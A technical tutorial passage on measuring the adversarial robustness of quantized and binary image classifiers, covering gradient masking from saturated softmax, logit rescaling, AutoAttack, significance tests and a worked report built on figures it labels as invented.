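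Rounding harms FGSM when it turns parts of the gradient into zero. A small gradient alone does no harm, because FGSM uses only the sign, so a value of 10⁻¹⁷ still moves the pixel by the full budget. At a margin of 40, the term that lowers the correct logit rounds to zero, but the other classes' probabilities, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ each, survive because floating-point formats can store very small numbers near zero. The FGSM step is then computed only to raise the other classes' logits. The remaining gradient values may also round to zero during backpropagation. At margins of roughly 90 to 100, the other classes' probabilities round to zero too, so the whole gradient is zero and FGSM can't change the image.

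Dividing all the logits by 4 turns the margin of 40 into 10 and brings 1 − p_y back to 4 × 10⁻⁴. The division doesn't change the order of the logits, so every prediction stays the same. The tester uses the divided logits only to compute the gradient and can score the resulting images on the unmodified network.

Rescaling the logits also changes how much each incorrect class contributes to the gradient. If one incorrect class has a logit 20 below that of the correct class and another has a logit 24 below, their probabilities differ by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the second contributes almost nothing by comparison. After division by 4, the factor is only 2.7. Dividing by a very large number would give all nine incorrect classes nearly equal weight, including those that the attack could never reach within the perturbation budget. The divisor should be large enough to restore the lost terms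 but not much larger.

Softmax saturation can also produce zero gradients in full-precision networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found this in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, using networks that classify bubbles on scanned ballots as filled or empty. One image produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability was then about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, too small for normal single-precision numbers, and the gradient was zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient. On a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the first PGD step had a zero gradient for all 1,000 images tested.

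Mahmood and colleagues then attacked this ResNet-20 with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With cross-entropy as the loss, accuracy stayed at 100% even at a budget of 255/255, which is enough to replace any image with any other. With a loss based on the difference between the two logits, accuracy fell to 0% at that budget but was still 100% at 8/255 and 92% at 32/255. A second ResNet-20, whose training set included ambiguous marks, scored 30% at 8/255 with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit difference. Only the first of these masked networks was hard to fool at small budgets, so masking makes a robustness figure unreliable without showing what the true figure is.

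Binary networks had shown this years before Mahmood and colleagues reported it, believing they were the first to observe it in classifiers without a defence against attack.

### The first binary networks under attack

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, trained three versions of small convolutional networks on the MNIST digits: a full-precision network, a binary network with weights and activations of ±1 except in its first layer, and the same binary network with a small learned factor in its hidden layers that shrank the activations. They computed gradients with the straight-through estimator, so rounding alone couldn't reduce the gradient to zero.

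The table gives accuracies in per cent for the largest networks, which have 256 filters in the first layer, at ε = 0.3. The last column uses FGSM images computed on a small surrogate of each network.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM with own gradient | FGSM images from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9 | 17 | 73 |
| Binary, unscaled | 97.7 | 78 | 39 |
| Binary, scaled | 98.8 | 16 | 54 |

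The unscaled binary network looks far more robust than the other two when attacked with its own gradient, but it is the weakest on the borrowed images. The surrogates may have imitated some networks better than others, so the differences in the last column aren't exact. But the unscaled network's accuracy was 39 points lower on images made from a rough imitation of it than on images made from its own gradient, which wouldn't happen if that gradient were a good guide for the attack. The network with the learned factor is just as binary but doesn't show this anomaly.

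Galloway and colleagues traced the difference to the logits. In the 64-filter version, the unscaled network's logits were about four times as large as those of the other two. A sum of many products of ±1 tends to be larger than a sum involving the small weights of an ordinary network. This would also fit the rise in apparent robustness with size, from 59% accuracy with 64 filters to 70% with 128 and 78% with 256.

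They compared the effect to defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a large number, called the temperature, and removes the division when the network is used. The logits then become far too large for softmax, so gradient attacks fail. Attackers defeated the defence by dividing the logits by a rough guess of the temperature, or by computing the attack on another model.

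Galloway and colleagues suspected that binary networks also have a kind of masking that rescaling cannot fix. They trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs and made one hidden layer binary. The network learned the task, but the derivative of its output had sharp edges and peaks. With twice as many hidden units, the derivative was flat almost everywhere. An attack that follows such a derivative gets little information about where the decision boundary lies.

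Galloway and colleagues got their best results against a strong iterative attack by rounding the weights of one layer at random, with a new draw at each forward pass. After 100 attack steps, a 64-filter network of this kind kept 71% accuracy, while nearly all the full-precision networks fell to zero. After 1,000 steps, the randomized network kept 38%. They explained that the network changes slightly at each step, which gives the attack inconsistent directions. Athalye and colleagues soon afterwards classified this as another form of masking and showed that an attacker can deal with it by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step. The 71% was measured without that averaging, so it probably overstates how hard the network was to fool.

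### Rescaled logits on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) tested the logit explanation most thoroughly, in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. They trained binary networks on CIFAR-10, some with binary weights only and others with binary activations too, and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. FGSM used a random start, and PGD took 20 steps of 2/255. They then repeated both attacks with rescaled logits. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the scale chosen separately for each image.

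| Network | FGSM | FGSM, rescaled | PGD | PGD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 7.62 | 5.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 40.49 | 2.51 | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 40.84 | 19.09 | 8.57 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16, full precision | 11.01 | 9.66 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 57.55 | 3.43 | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 79.92 | 15.39 | 78.01 | 0.02 |

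Under the standard attack, the ResNet-18 with binary weights seems to beat the full-precision one by 33 points. After the logits are rescaled, it is nearly 3 points behind. The most striking case is the VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, which kept 78% accuracy under ordinary PGD and almost none after rescaling. Its clean accuracy was 89.69%, so someone who ran only the standard attacks would have concluded that binarization had nearly solved the problem of adversarial examples.

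Running the standard attack for longer didn't expose the problem. With 20 random restarts instead of one, PGD lowered the binary-weight ResNet-18's accuracy from 27% to 18% and the fully binary VGG-16's from 78% to 59%. Tuning the step size didn't bring the binary ResNet-18s to zero either.

Rescaling the logits can also lower the original network's accuracy under attack. FGSM reduced a full-precision ResNet-50 to 21.64% accuracy and its binary-weight counterpart to 57.62%. With rescaled logits, the accuracies were 5.70% and 5.35%. A tester who rescaled only the compressed model's logits would have made it look about 16 points worse than the original, although the two were nearly equal when both were rescaled.

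The networks with binary activations kept 15% to 27% accuracy under rescaled FGSM but less than 1% under rescaled PGD. The straight-through estimator may explain part of this gap, because only rounded activations require it and PGD can correct a poor first direction in later steps.

Gupta and Ajanthan also measured the gradients of 500 correctly classified images on the ResNet-18s and reported the average Euclidean length of the sign vector, which is about 55 if none of its 3,072 entries is zero. It was 55 for the full-precision network but 44 for the one with binary weights. If saturation sets a whole image's gradient to zero at once, an average of 44 means that about a fifth of the images had no gradient at all. FGSM would not move those images from their random starting points. The network with binary weights and activations also averaged 55, so its gradients contained practically no zeros,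 yet rescaling cut its accuracy under FGSM by more than half. Counting zero gradients is therefore a useful check, but it can't rule out masking.

### How to choose the scale

Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the logits by a positive number β, so dividing by 4 corresponds to β = 0.25. They propose two ways of choosing β, both based on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value.

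The simpler method looks at the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly the network stretches a signal in different directions. It sets β to 1 divided by their mean over 100 test images. The mean was 35.3 for the binary-weight ResNet-18 and 8.1 for the full-precision one, so the method divides their logits by about 35 and 8. It then checks that softmax isn't saturated. To keep 1 − p_y above a chosen threshold ρ, it requires

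β < −log( ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ) / γ,

where d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. With ten classes and their setting of ρ = 0.01, the top of the fraction is 6.79. For the earlier image with a margin of 40 over every rival, β must be below 0.17, which means dividing the logits by at least 5.9. The exact threshold matters little. PGD left at most 0.15% accuracy on any of their ResNet-18s without adversarial training when ρ ranged from 0.00001 to 0.2.

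The second method chooses a separate β for each image. It tries 100 values and keeps the one that makes the input gradient change fastest as the pixels change, measured by the size of the matrix of second derivatives. This size is zero when β is zero and approaches zero again when β is very large, so it has a maximum in between. The logits and the Jacobian don't depend on β, so the search needs only one run through the network. On a 2018-generation graphics card, one image took 0.093 seconds, compared with 0.016 seconds for the simpler method and 0.015 for plain FGSM. The full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 16 minutes with images processed one at a time.

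Using the same scale for every network is risky. Setting β = 0.1 weakened FGSM against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose accuracy under attack rose from 62.38% to 69.52%. That network's probabilities weren't saturated to begin with, and the better methods lowered its accuracy by only about a point. A tester who doesn't want to compute Jacobians could run FGSM with the logits divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and count the attack on an image as successful if any of the seven versions fools the network. Including 1 makes the test at least as strong as plain FGSM. Both models in a comparison should get the same seven attempts.

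Mahmood and colleagues avoided softmax by replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits, but this seems to suit one-step attacks less well. Gupta and Ajanthan tried a loss of this type on the ResNet-18s. Under FGSM, it reduced the binary-weight network's accuracy from 40.49% to 19.72% but raised the full-precision network's from 7.62% to 19.48%. Under PGD, it reduced both networks' accuracy to zero.

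Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in binary ImageNet networks, however, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely. Designers usually keep the first and last layers of these networks in floating point and add scaling factors to the layers in between, because fully binary networks learn ImageNet poorly. Those factors have much the same effect as the learned factor in the scaled MNIST networks. Binary weights therefore don't mask gradients by themselves, and the size of the logits seems to matter more than the number of bits.

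### Five signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also listed five signs of masking, several of which appeared in the networks described here.

| Sign | Did it appear? |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | No. PGD was always at least slightly stronger in the tests by Gupta and Ajanthan, though by only 2 points on the fully binary VGG-16 |
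| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | Yes, in the tests by Galloway and colleagues and by Gupta and Ajanthan |
| An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero | Yes, in the full-precision ballot networks of Mahmood and colleagues |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Probably. The Square Attack, a guided random search, left the binary-weight ResNet-18 at 0.41%, against 26.98% for PGD |
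| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | Yes in the ballot networks, where accuracy rose from 17% at 4/255 to 65% at 16/255; no in the binary ResNet-18 |

The black-box comparison was the most reliable of these for quantized networks. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked each binary network with PGD images generated from its full-precision counterpart, and these did more damage than images generated from the binary network itself. Extra PGD iterations did not strengthen the attack, which they took as a further sign of masking.

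Raising the budget did not reveal the problem in Gupta and Ajanthan's binary ResNet-18, because accuracy fell as the budget grew, just as it does for a network with good gradients. They attribute the drop to the random start, which moves the image farther when the budget is larger and can lower accuracy on its own. FGSM without a random start avoids this complication.

Athalye and colleagues warn that their list of signs may not cover every case, so a network that shows none of them could still have masked gradients. A sign can also appear when gradients aren't masked. For example, FGSM can beat PGD because PGD's step size is badly chosen.

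### From one bit to eight

Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary networks, although they expect their attack to work on other quantized networks that have the same problem. The problem is probably rare in 8-bit networks. Post-training quantization at 8 bits barely changes the weights, so the logits stay close to their original size. The straight-through estimator is also a much better approximation with 256 levels per activation than with two.

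Rehman and Shafique's brain-signal results support this. Images computed with the 8-bit network's own gradient did very slightly more damage to both 8-bit versions of EEGNet than images computed with the full-precision network's gradient, as expected if the gradient isn't masked. The cosine similarity between the 8-bit and full-precision gradients was 0.998. The result was similar for ShallowConvNet after post-training quantization, with a cosine similarity of 0.996.

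This is good evidence that 8-bit rounding doesn't spoil the gradient, but weaker evidence about the effect of saturated softmax outputs. The full-precision networks classified only about 57% of clean signals correctly, so they probably weren't certain enough to produce margins of 20 or 40. CIFAR-10 classifiers with 95% clean accuracy are often very certain. If the original network has oversized logits, the 8-bit version will too, and plain FGSM will overstate the robustness of both.

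*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports much lower similarity. For patch attacks, the cosine similarity between the 32-bit network's gradients and those of its quantized versions was 0.28 at 8 bits, 0.13 at 5 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits. The paper also says that quantization disrupts PGD gradients more than patch gradients, citing a mean squared difference at 8 bits of 0.18 for PGD and 0.004 for patches. That measure depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two attacks.

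A drop in cosine from 0.998 to 0.28 is too large for 8-bit rounding alone to explain. Differences in training are one possible cause, because even two full-precision networks with different random starts can have quite different gradients. A low cosine also doesn't prove masking, since a compressed network's gradient may point in a new direction and still be very accurate about how to increase that network's own loss. Comparing own and borrowed images tests for masking directly, while the cosine only measures how far the two networks' gradients have diverged.

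Huckelberry and colleagues also attribute the poor results of two attacks on 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks to gradient masking. This explanation suits ZOO, which estimates the gradient by comparing the confidence scores of slightly different images. If rounding makes the scores identical, the estimate is zero. The explanation suits the Square Attack less well, because that attack doesn't estimate gradients. A simpler explanation is that 8-bit probabilities change in steps of about 1/256. Once the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than roughly 8, the network outputs the same maximum confidence whatever the exact margin, so the scores don't show whether a change to the image has helped the attack. This would also explain why the attacks that use only labels still succeeded.

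Some security advice treats masking as a general property of quantized models. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models on local hardware, argues that rounding makes gradients vanish and that attacks computed on a full-precision surrogate often succeed more against quantized models than against unquantized ones. The review cites earlier work but doesn't test this claim, and the results for images are mixed. Images made on a surrogate did more damage to binary networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, Galloway and colleagues found almost no difference between full-precision and scaled binary networks, and Huckelberry and colleagues found almost none between floating-point and 8-bit ones.

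An 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier's margins on clean images show whether saturation is likely, and measuring them takes one forward pass per image. If many margins exceed about 20, plain FGSM is unreliable for both the original and the 8-bit model, and the tester should repeat the attack on both with rescaled logits.

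## Comparing the two models and checking with stronger attacks

Dividing adversarial accuracy by clean accuracy can reverse the order of two models. For example, if the original model has 92% accuracy on clean images and 30% under FGSM, and the compressed model has 86% and 29%, the original has the higher adversarial accuracy but the lower ratio (32.6% versus 33.7%).

### Which measure to use

The undivided figure measures how often the device would be right if someone attacked every image. It is also the figure to compare with published results. The ratio estimates how often the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so it is useful for studying the attack separately from the errors that compression causes on clean images.

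The ratio tends to make the less accurate model look more robust. The images that a network misclassifies only after compression were probably close to a decision boundary already, and the attack would have changed the prediction for most of them anyway. Suppose a network classifies 9,200 of 10,000 images correctly, and compression reduces that to 8,600. If the same 3,000 images survive the attack, the ratio rises from 3,000/9,200 to 3,000/8,600, or from 32.6% to 34.9%, even though no image has become harder to attack. A fairer ratio uses only the images that both models classify correctly before the attack, as Ravikumar and colleagues did in their transfer tests. Here it gives 34.9% for both models.

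A test report can give the undivided figure first and the ratio on shared images next to it. If the two measures rank the models differently, neither model is clearly more robust.

### Sampling error and a paired test

The test images are a sample of the photographs that a classifier might be given, so an accuracy p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 40% accuracy, this is about 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.5 for 1,000. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

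If the tester had used a different sample for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. But both models face the same photographs, and most of these are easy for both or hard for both. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by counting only the photographs on which the models differ. Suppose that, of 10,000 attacked images, 400 are right only for the original and 520 only for the compressed model. The statistic is

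(520 − 400)² / (520 + 400) = 15.7.

If the two models were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and 15.7 less than once in 10,000 tests. Each of the 920 images would be like a coin toss, so the compressed model's share would usually fall between about 430 and 490, well below 520. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.6 to 1.8 points. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the counts would be 40 and 52 and the statistic only 1.6. Equally accurate models would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

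The test requires a record of which images each model classified correctly, so two accuracy percentages from a paper are not enough. It also works when each model faces its own FGSM images, because the tester can pair the images by source photograph. Someone who compares 20 compressed variants with the original should expect about one to exceed 3.84 by chance even if none of them differs from the original, and should raise the threshold to about 9.1.

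### Training runs and crossing curves

A large McNemar statistic shows that two particular networks differ, but not that the compression method caused the difference, because another training run might have given a different result. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.54 points over three training seeds for two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the original and compressed models vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a single gap of 1.2 points is weak evidence about the method. Training the original three to five times, compressing each copy and reporting every gap gives better evidence.

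The ranking can also depend on the budget. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented. They are for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and a version of it with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, made by quantization-aware training.

| Budget | Original, FGSM | Compressed, FGSM | Original, PGD | Compressed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| 2/255 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
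| 4/255 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 67.5 |
| 8/255 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 16/255 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 11.8 | 11.5 |

The FGSM curves cross between 4/255 and 8/255. Testing only at 4/255 would show a tie, while testing only at 8/255 would suggest that compression helped. The PGD curves don't cross. At 8/255, switching from FGSM to PGD lowers accuracy by 6.1 points for the original model and 8.2 for the compressed one, so the apparent gain came from FGSM working less well on the compressed model. In other cases, crossing curves can reflect a real difference between models, for example when one model has fewer images than the other both just inside a decision boundary and far from it.

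### An order for the checks

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that FGSM was "never intended to be a strong attack" and should never be the only attack in an evaluation. Their advice was for researchers who propose defences, but anyone who reports that compression made a network more robust is making the same kind of claim and needs the same evidence.

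The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious. Both models should go through all of them with the same settings.

| Check | What it can reveal | Result that should stop the report |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | A loss that bends sharply right next to the images | Accuracy clearly below that under plain FGSM |
| PGD with more steps and restarts | Overshooting, or a poor first direction | Accuracy above that under FGSM, or still falling when the steps double |
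| AutoAttack | A bad step size or a saturated softmax | A large drop below PGD, or a warning from the software |
| Query-based attack | Gradients that mislead every white-box attack | Accuracy below that under PGD |
| Transfer test | The same fault, without thousands of queries per image | Borrowed images that do more damage than the model's own |

Stopping the report means withholding the comparison until the tester has found the cause and fixed the attack. A moderate drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD is normal, but if it changes which model is more accurate, the tester has to discard the FGSM ranking.

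Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes several of the signs of masking listed earlier, but they warn against following it blindly, since a bad defence could pass every item. They also note that running several near-copies of one attack, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, adds little.

### How many PGD steps are enough

Ten attack steps can be too few. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested spiking networks, whose units exchange binary pulses over several time steps. The method randomly rounds each input pixel up or down, so it quantizes the input rather than the weights. One of the adversarially trained networks scored as follows on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with and without the random rounding.

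| Attack | Without random rounding | With random rounding |
|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 19.56% | 30.09% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 19.05% | 30.22% |
| PGD, 30 steps | 13.84% | 24.77% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 13.15% | 24.05% |
| Auto-PGD, 10 steps | 17.31% | 43.41% |

A tester who stopped at ten steps would have concluded that repeating the step barely strengthens the attack. In the last row, Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, beats ten-step PGD on the ordinary input but does much worse on the random one, so an attack's name is not a reliable guide to its strength. Auto-PGD measures its progress by comparing loss values, and random rounding probably makes those values too noisy to compare.

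Liu and colleagues also average the accuracies over the five attacks, which gives 30.51% for the network with random rounding. An attacker would use the most effective attack, so the relevant figure is 24.05% or less. They also report that an undefended network scored 0.00% under four of the attacks but exactly 10.00% under Auto-PGD, which looks like a software fault. A CIFAR-10 classifier scores exactly 10% when it assigns every image to the same class, which can happen when its logits overflow into invalid numbers.

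Restarts and extra steps also have limits. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a high step count doesn't guarantee a strong attack. On 43 networks built to resist L∞ attacks, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 54.8% to 54.0%. Changing the loss function that Auto-PGD maximizes lowered it by another 5.5 points.

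### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings. It tries each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. The first steps are twice the budget long. At set points (after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and so on), the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far.
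2. Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
3. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that carries the image into each of the nine wrong classes.
4. The Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It reads the model's scores but no gradients.

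In its untargeted form, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 40 and the next two have 20 and 15, the loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Dividing every logit by 4 leaves it at −0.8. The second attack therefore copes with oversized logits without asking the tester to choose a scale. It doesn't cope with rounded activations, which still need a straight-through estimator.

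Croce and Hein tested a full-precision CIFAR-10 network that had 93.52% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was still 89.48% after 100 steps of the first attack, but the second attack reduced it to 0.00%. The network's developers had claimed 31.4% accuracy under attack. Across 49 deterministic networks from published papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the claimed figure in 13 cases and more than 30 points below in eight.

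Using different attacks also helps because they succeed on different images. A network from 2019 had 33.61% accuracy under the targeted Auto-PGD and 31.19% under FAB, but it classified only 29.35% of the images correctly under all four attacks. A tester who combines separate attacks should count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it.

AutoAttack needs about 1,900 gradient computations and 5,000 further forward passes for an image on which all of its attacks fail. It finishes quickly on ordinary networks because the first attack succeeds on nearly all images.

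Many researchers save time by testing fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at 40% accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and omits FAB, and its results are about 0.5 points higher than the public leaderboard's. The easier subset and the missing attack could each explain the difference. Because every model was tested on the same images, this difference matters less for comparisons within the paper than for comparisons with other papers.

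### What RobustBench accepts and what it has had to correct

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them under attack, whether with AutoAttack or an attack designed for that network. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack. The leaderboard may lag behind current research, since Bunzel found no entry published after 2024.

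Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard networks whose input gradients are generally zero, networks with random forward passes, and networks that solve an optimization problem for each image. A quantized network with rounded activations falls under the first exclusion if the tester uses the exact gradients of the rounding. AutoAttack can run on it with a straight-through estimator, but the estimator is then part of the attack and should be reported. The leaderboard marks only two entries as compressed models, both pruned.

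The best AutoAttack result given in the first section, 75.3%, belongs to the entry in second place. The reason for its demotion matters to anyone who tests compressed networks. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator before each activation function of a finished network. The operator replaces every value close to its channel's average with that average. Small variations around the average then have no effect, and the true derivative there is zero, just as it is between two rounding thresholds. The leaderboard lists two networks with this change.

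| Base network | Before the change | After it, AutoAttack | After it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The adapted attack is Auto-PGD with a usable substitute for the operator's derivative. AutoAttack alone measured gains of 1.6 and 1.0 points, but the adapted attack measured losses of 0.6 and 2.1 points. Someone who compares a network before and after quantization could make the same mistake of trusting gains measured with an unadapted attack.

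Leaderboard figures should come from the leaderboard itself. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 64.58% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 with 87.33% clean accuracy, but RobustBench lists 60.73% for that network and 64.58% for a much larger one.

### Query-based attacks and transfer

The Square Attack is normally weaker than a gradient attack. On the sounder networks in Croce and Hein's tests, it left accuracy roughly 4 to 9 points higher than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did. For example, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 53.10% accuracy under the Square Attack and 44.75% under Auto-PGD. If the Square Attack instead lowers accuracy more than the gradient attack does, the gradients may be unreliable.

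This effect was large for a network that passes on only the largest activations in each layer. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that to 39.99% and the Square Attack to 20.44%, while FAB failed on every image. The full AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran the Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Because of this case, the software now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images on the full test set) after the gradient attacks have finished.

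Query-based attacks are also useful for quantized models because they can run on the integer version that will ship. The Square Attack relies on small differences between scores, which an 8-bit output may not provide. Carlini and colleagues advise also running at least one attack that uses only the predicted labels, such as the Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. It is slow, but a few hundred images are enough to expose a serious fault.

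For the transfer test, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the tested model. For a compressed model, the original can be that substitute. RobustBench has an example of a network built on top of another, with an added block that solves a differential equation. The combined network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, and it fell to 64.20% when the test also included Auto-PGD images computed on the underlying network.

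A transfer test can miss a real weakness in the compressed model. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly from adversarially trained networks to ordinary ones, although they transfer well in the other direction and between networks of the same kind. So if compression has destroyed the robustness of an adversarially trained network, images computed on the original may rarely fool the compressed model, even though it has become easy to fool. Adding images computed on an ordinary network guards against this.

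### Two ways to score high on FGSM and low on PGD

Both faults arise in networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. Engineers sometimes fine-tune compressed models this way because it takes much less computation than training on PGD images.

The first is label leaking. In logistic regression, FGSM shifts the input by −ε · sign(w) when the true label is 1 and by +ε · sign(w) when it is 0, so the pattern alone reveals the label. The linear model can't use this, since the same pattern pushes its logit the wrong way, but a deep network can learn to recognize the pattern. The ImageNet network in which Kurakin and colleagues found the effect scored between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images, better than on clean ones at all four budgets. A comparable network without label leaking did worse on attacked images, as expected, scoring between 72.0% and 73.4% on them and 77.3% on clean ones.

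Kurakin and colleagues then found the same effect in an earlier MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained. Nobody had noticed it because it was small compared with the errors that the attack caused. Attacked accuracy above clean accuracy is therefore a sufficient reason to stop, but not a necessary one, since leaking can raise FGSM accuracy without lifting it that far. Repeating FGSM with the predicted label, or with a target class chosen without the true label, is a quick way to check for leaking.

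The second fault is catastrophic overfitting, a name from *Fast is better than free* (2020) for a sudden collapse during training in which accuracy under PGD drops to 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in their ResNet-18, which had 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Averaged over five seeds, their FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% adversarial accuracy, while training on ten-step PGD images ended at 50.48%.

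A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delays the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. The perturbation budget used in training also matters. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports results for FreeAT, another fast form of adversarial training, apparently with each network trained and tested at the same budget. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.23% at 8/255, 28.04% at 12/255, and 0.00% in all three runs at 16/255. Training on ten-step PGD images still gave 22.29% at 16/255.

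The remedy in *Fast is better than free* is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training and stop if it collapses. With 256 images, the standard error at 40% accuracy is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to zero. Anyone who fine-tunes a pruned or quantized network on FGSM images should do the same, because the compressed network's PGD accuracy may collapse even if the original's did not.

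### When FGSM alone is enough

FGSM works well as a regression test, which checks that a software update hasn't changed a model that was supposed to stay the same. The tester runs a saved set of FGSM images through each new build and compares the labels with those from the last accepted build. Many attacked images lie near decision boundaries, so small numerical changes are more likely to change their labels than those of clean images. If earlier updates changed at most five labels in 10,000 and the latest changes 40, the tester should find out why. Masked gradients aren't a problem here because the test isn't used to measure robustness. However, it can miss a new weakness to perturbations in directions that the saved set doesn't cover.

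The other good use of FGSM is screening out weak variants. If a product needs at least 30% accuracy under attack and a variant scores 12% under FGSM, the tester can drop it, because a stronger attack can't raise that accuracy. Every variant that meets the threshold should then be tested with PGD, since picking only those with the highest FGSM scores would favour any whose gradients are masked.

*Auto-ART* describes a related shortcut, which is to screen models with a quick-to-compute score called RDI before running a full attack. Screening sped up the work by a median factor of 30. RDI's ranking of ten adversarially trained networks had a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack's, which means that the two rankings put about 91% of pairs in the same order. That is accurate enough for a first sort, but RDI might put two closely matched models in the wrong order. *Auto-ART* also reports that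 an automatic check detected 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking. With so few cases, the reported confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%.

Screening many variants on the test images also makes the winner look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. A simple precaution is to screen on 5,000 of the images and run the final comparison on the other 5,000.

### A filled-in report

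This report continues the invented ResNet-18 example. All attacks use 8/255, and images that a model misclassifies before the attack count as failures.

| Test (10,000 images unless stated) | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| Random noise | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| FGSM | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 53.0% | 54.6% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 46.1% | 45.3% |
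| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| AutoAttack | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Square Attack alone | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| Boundary Attack, 500 images | 58.4% | 57.8% |
| PGD images from the other model | 48.3% | 47.9% |

- **Models:** adversarially trained ResNet-18 in 32-bit floating point; the same network with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations after quantization-aware training on PGD images.
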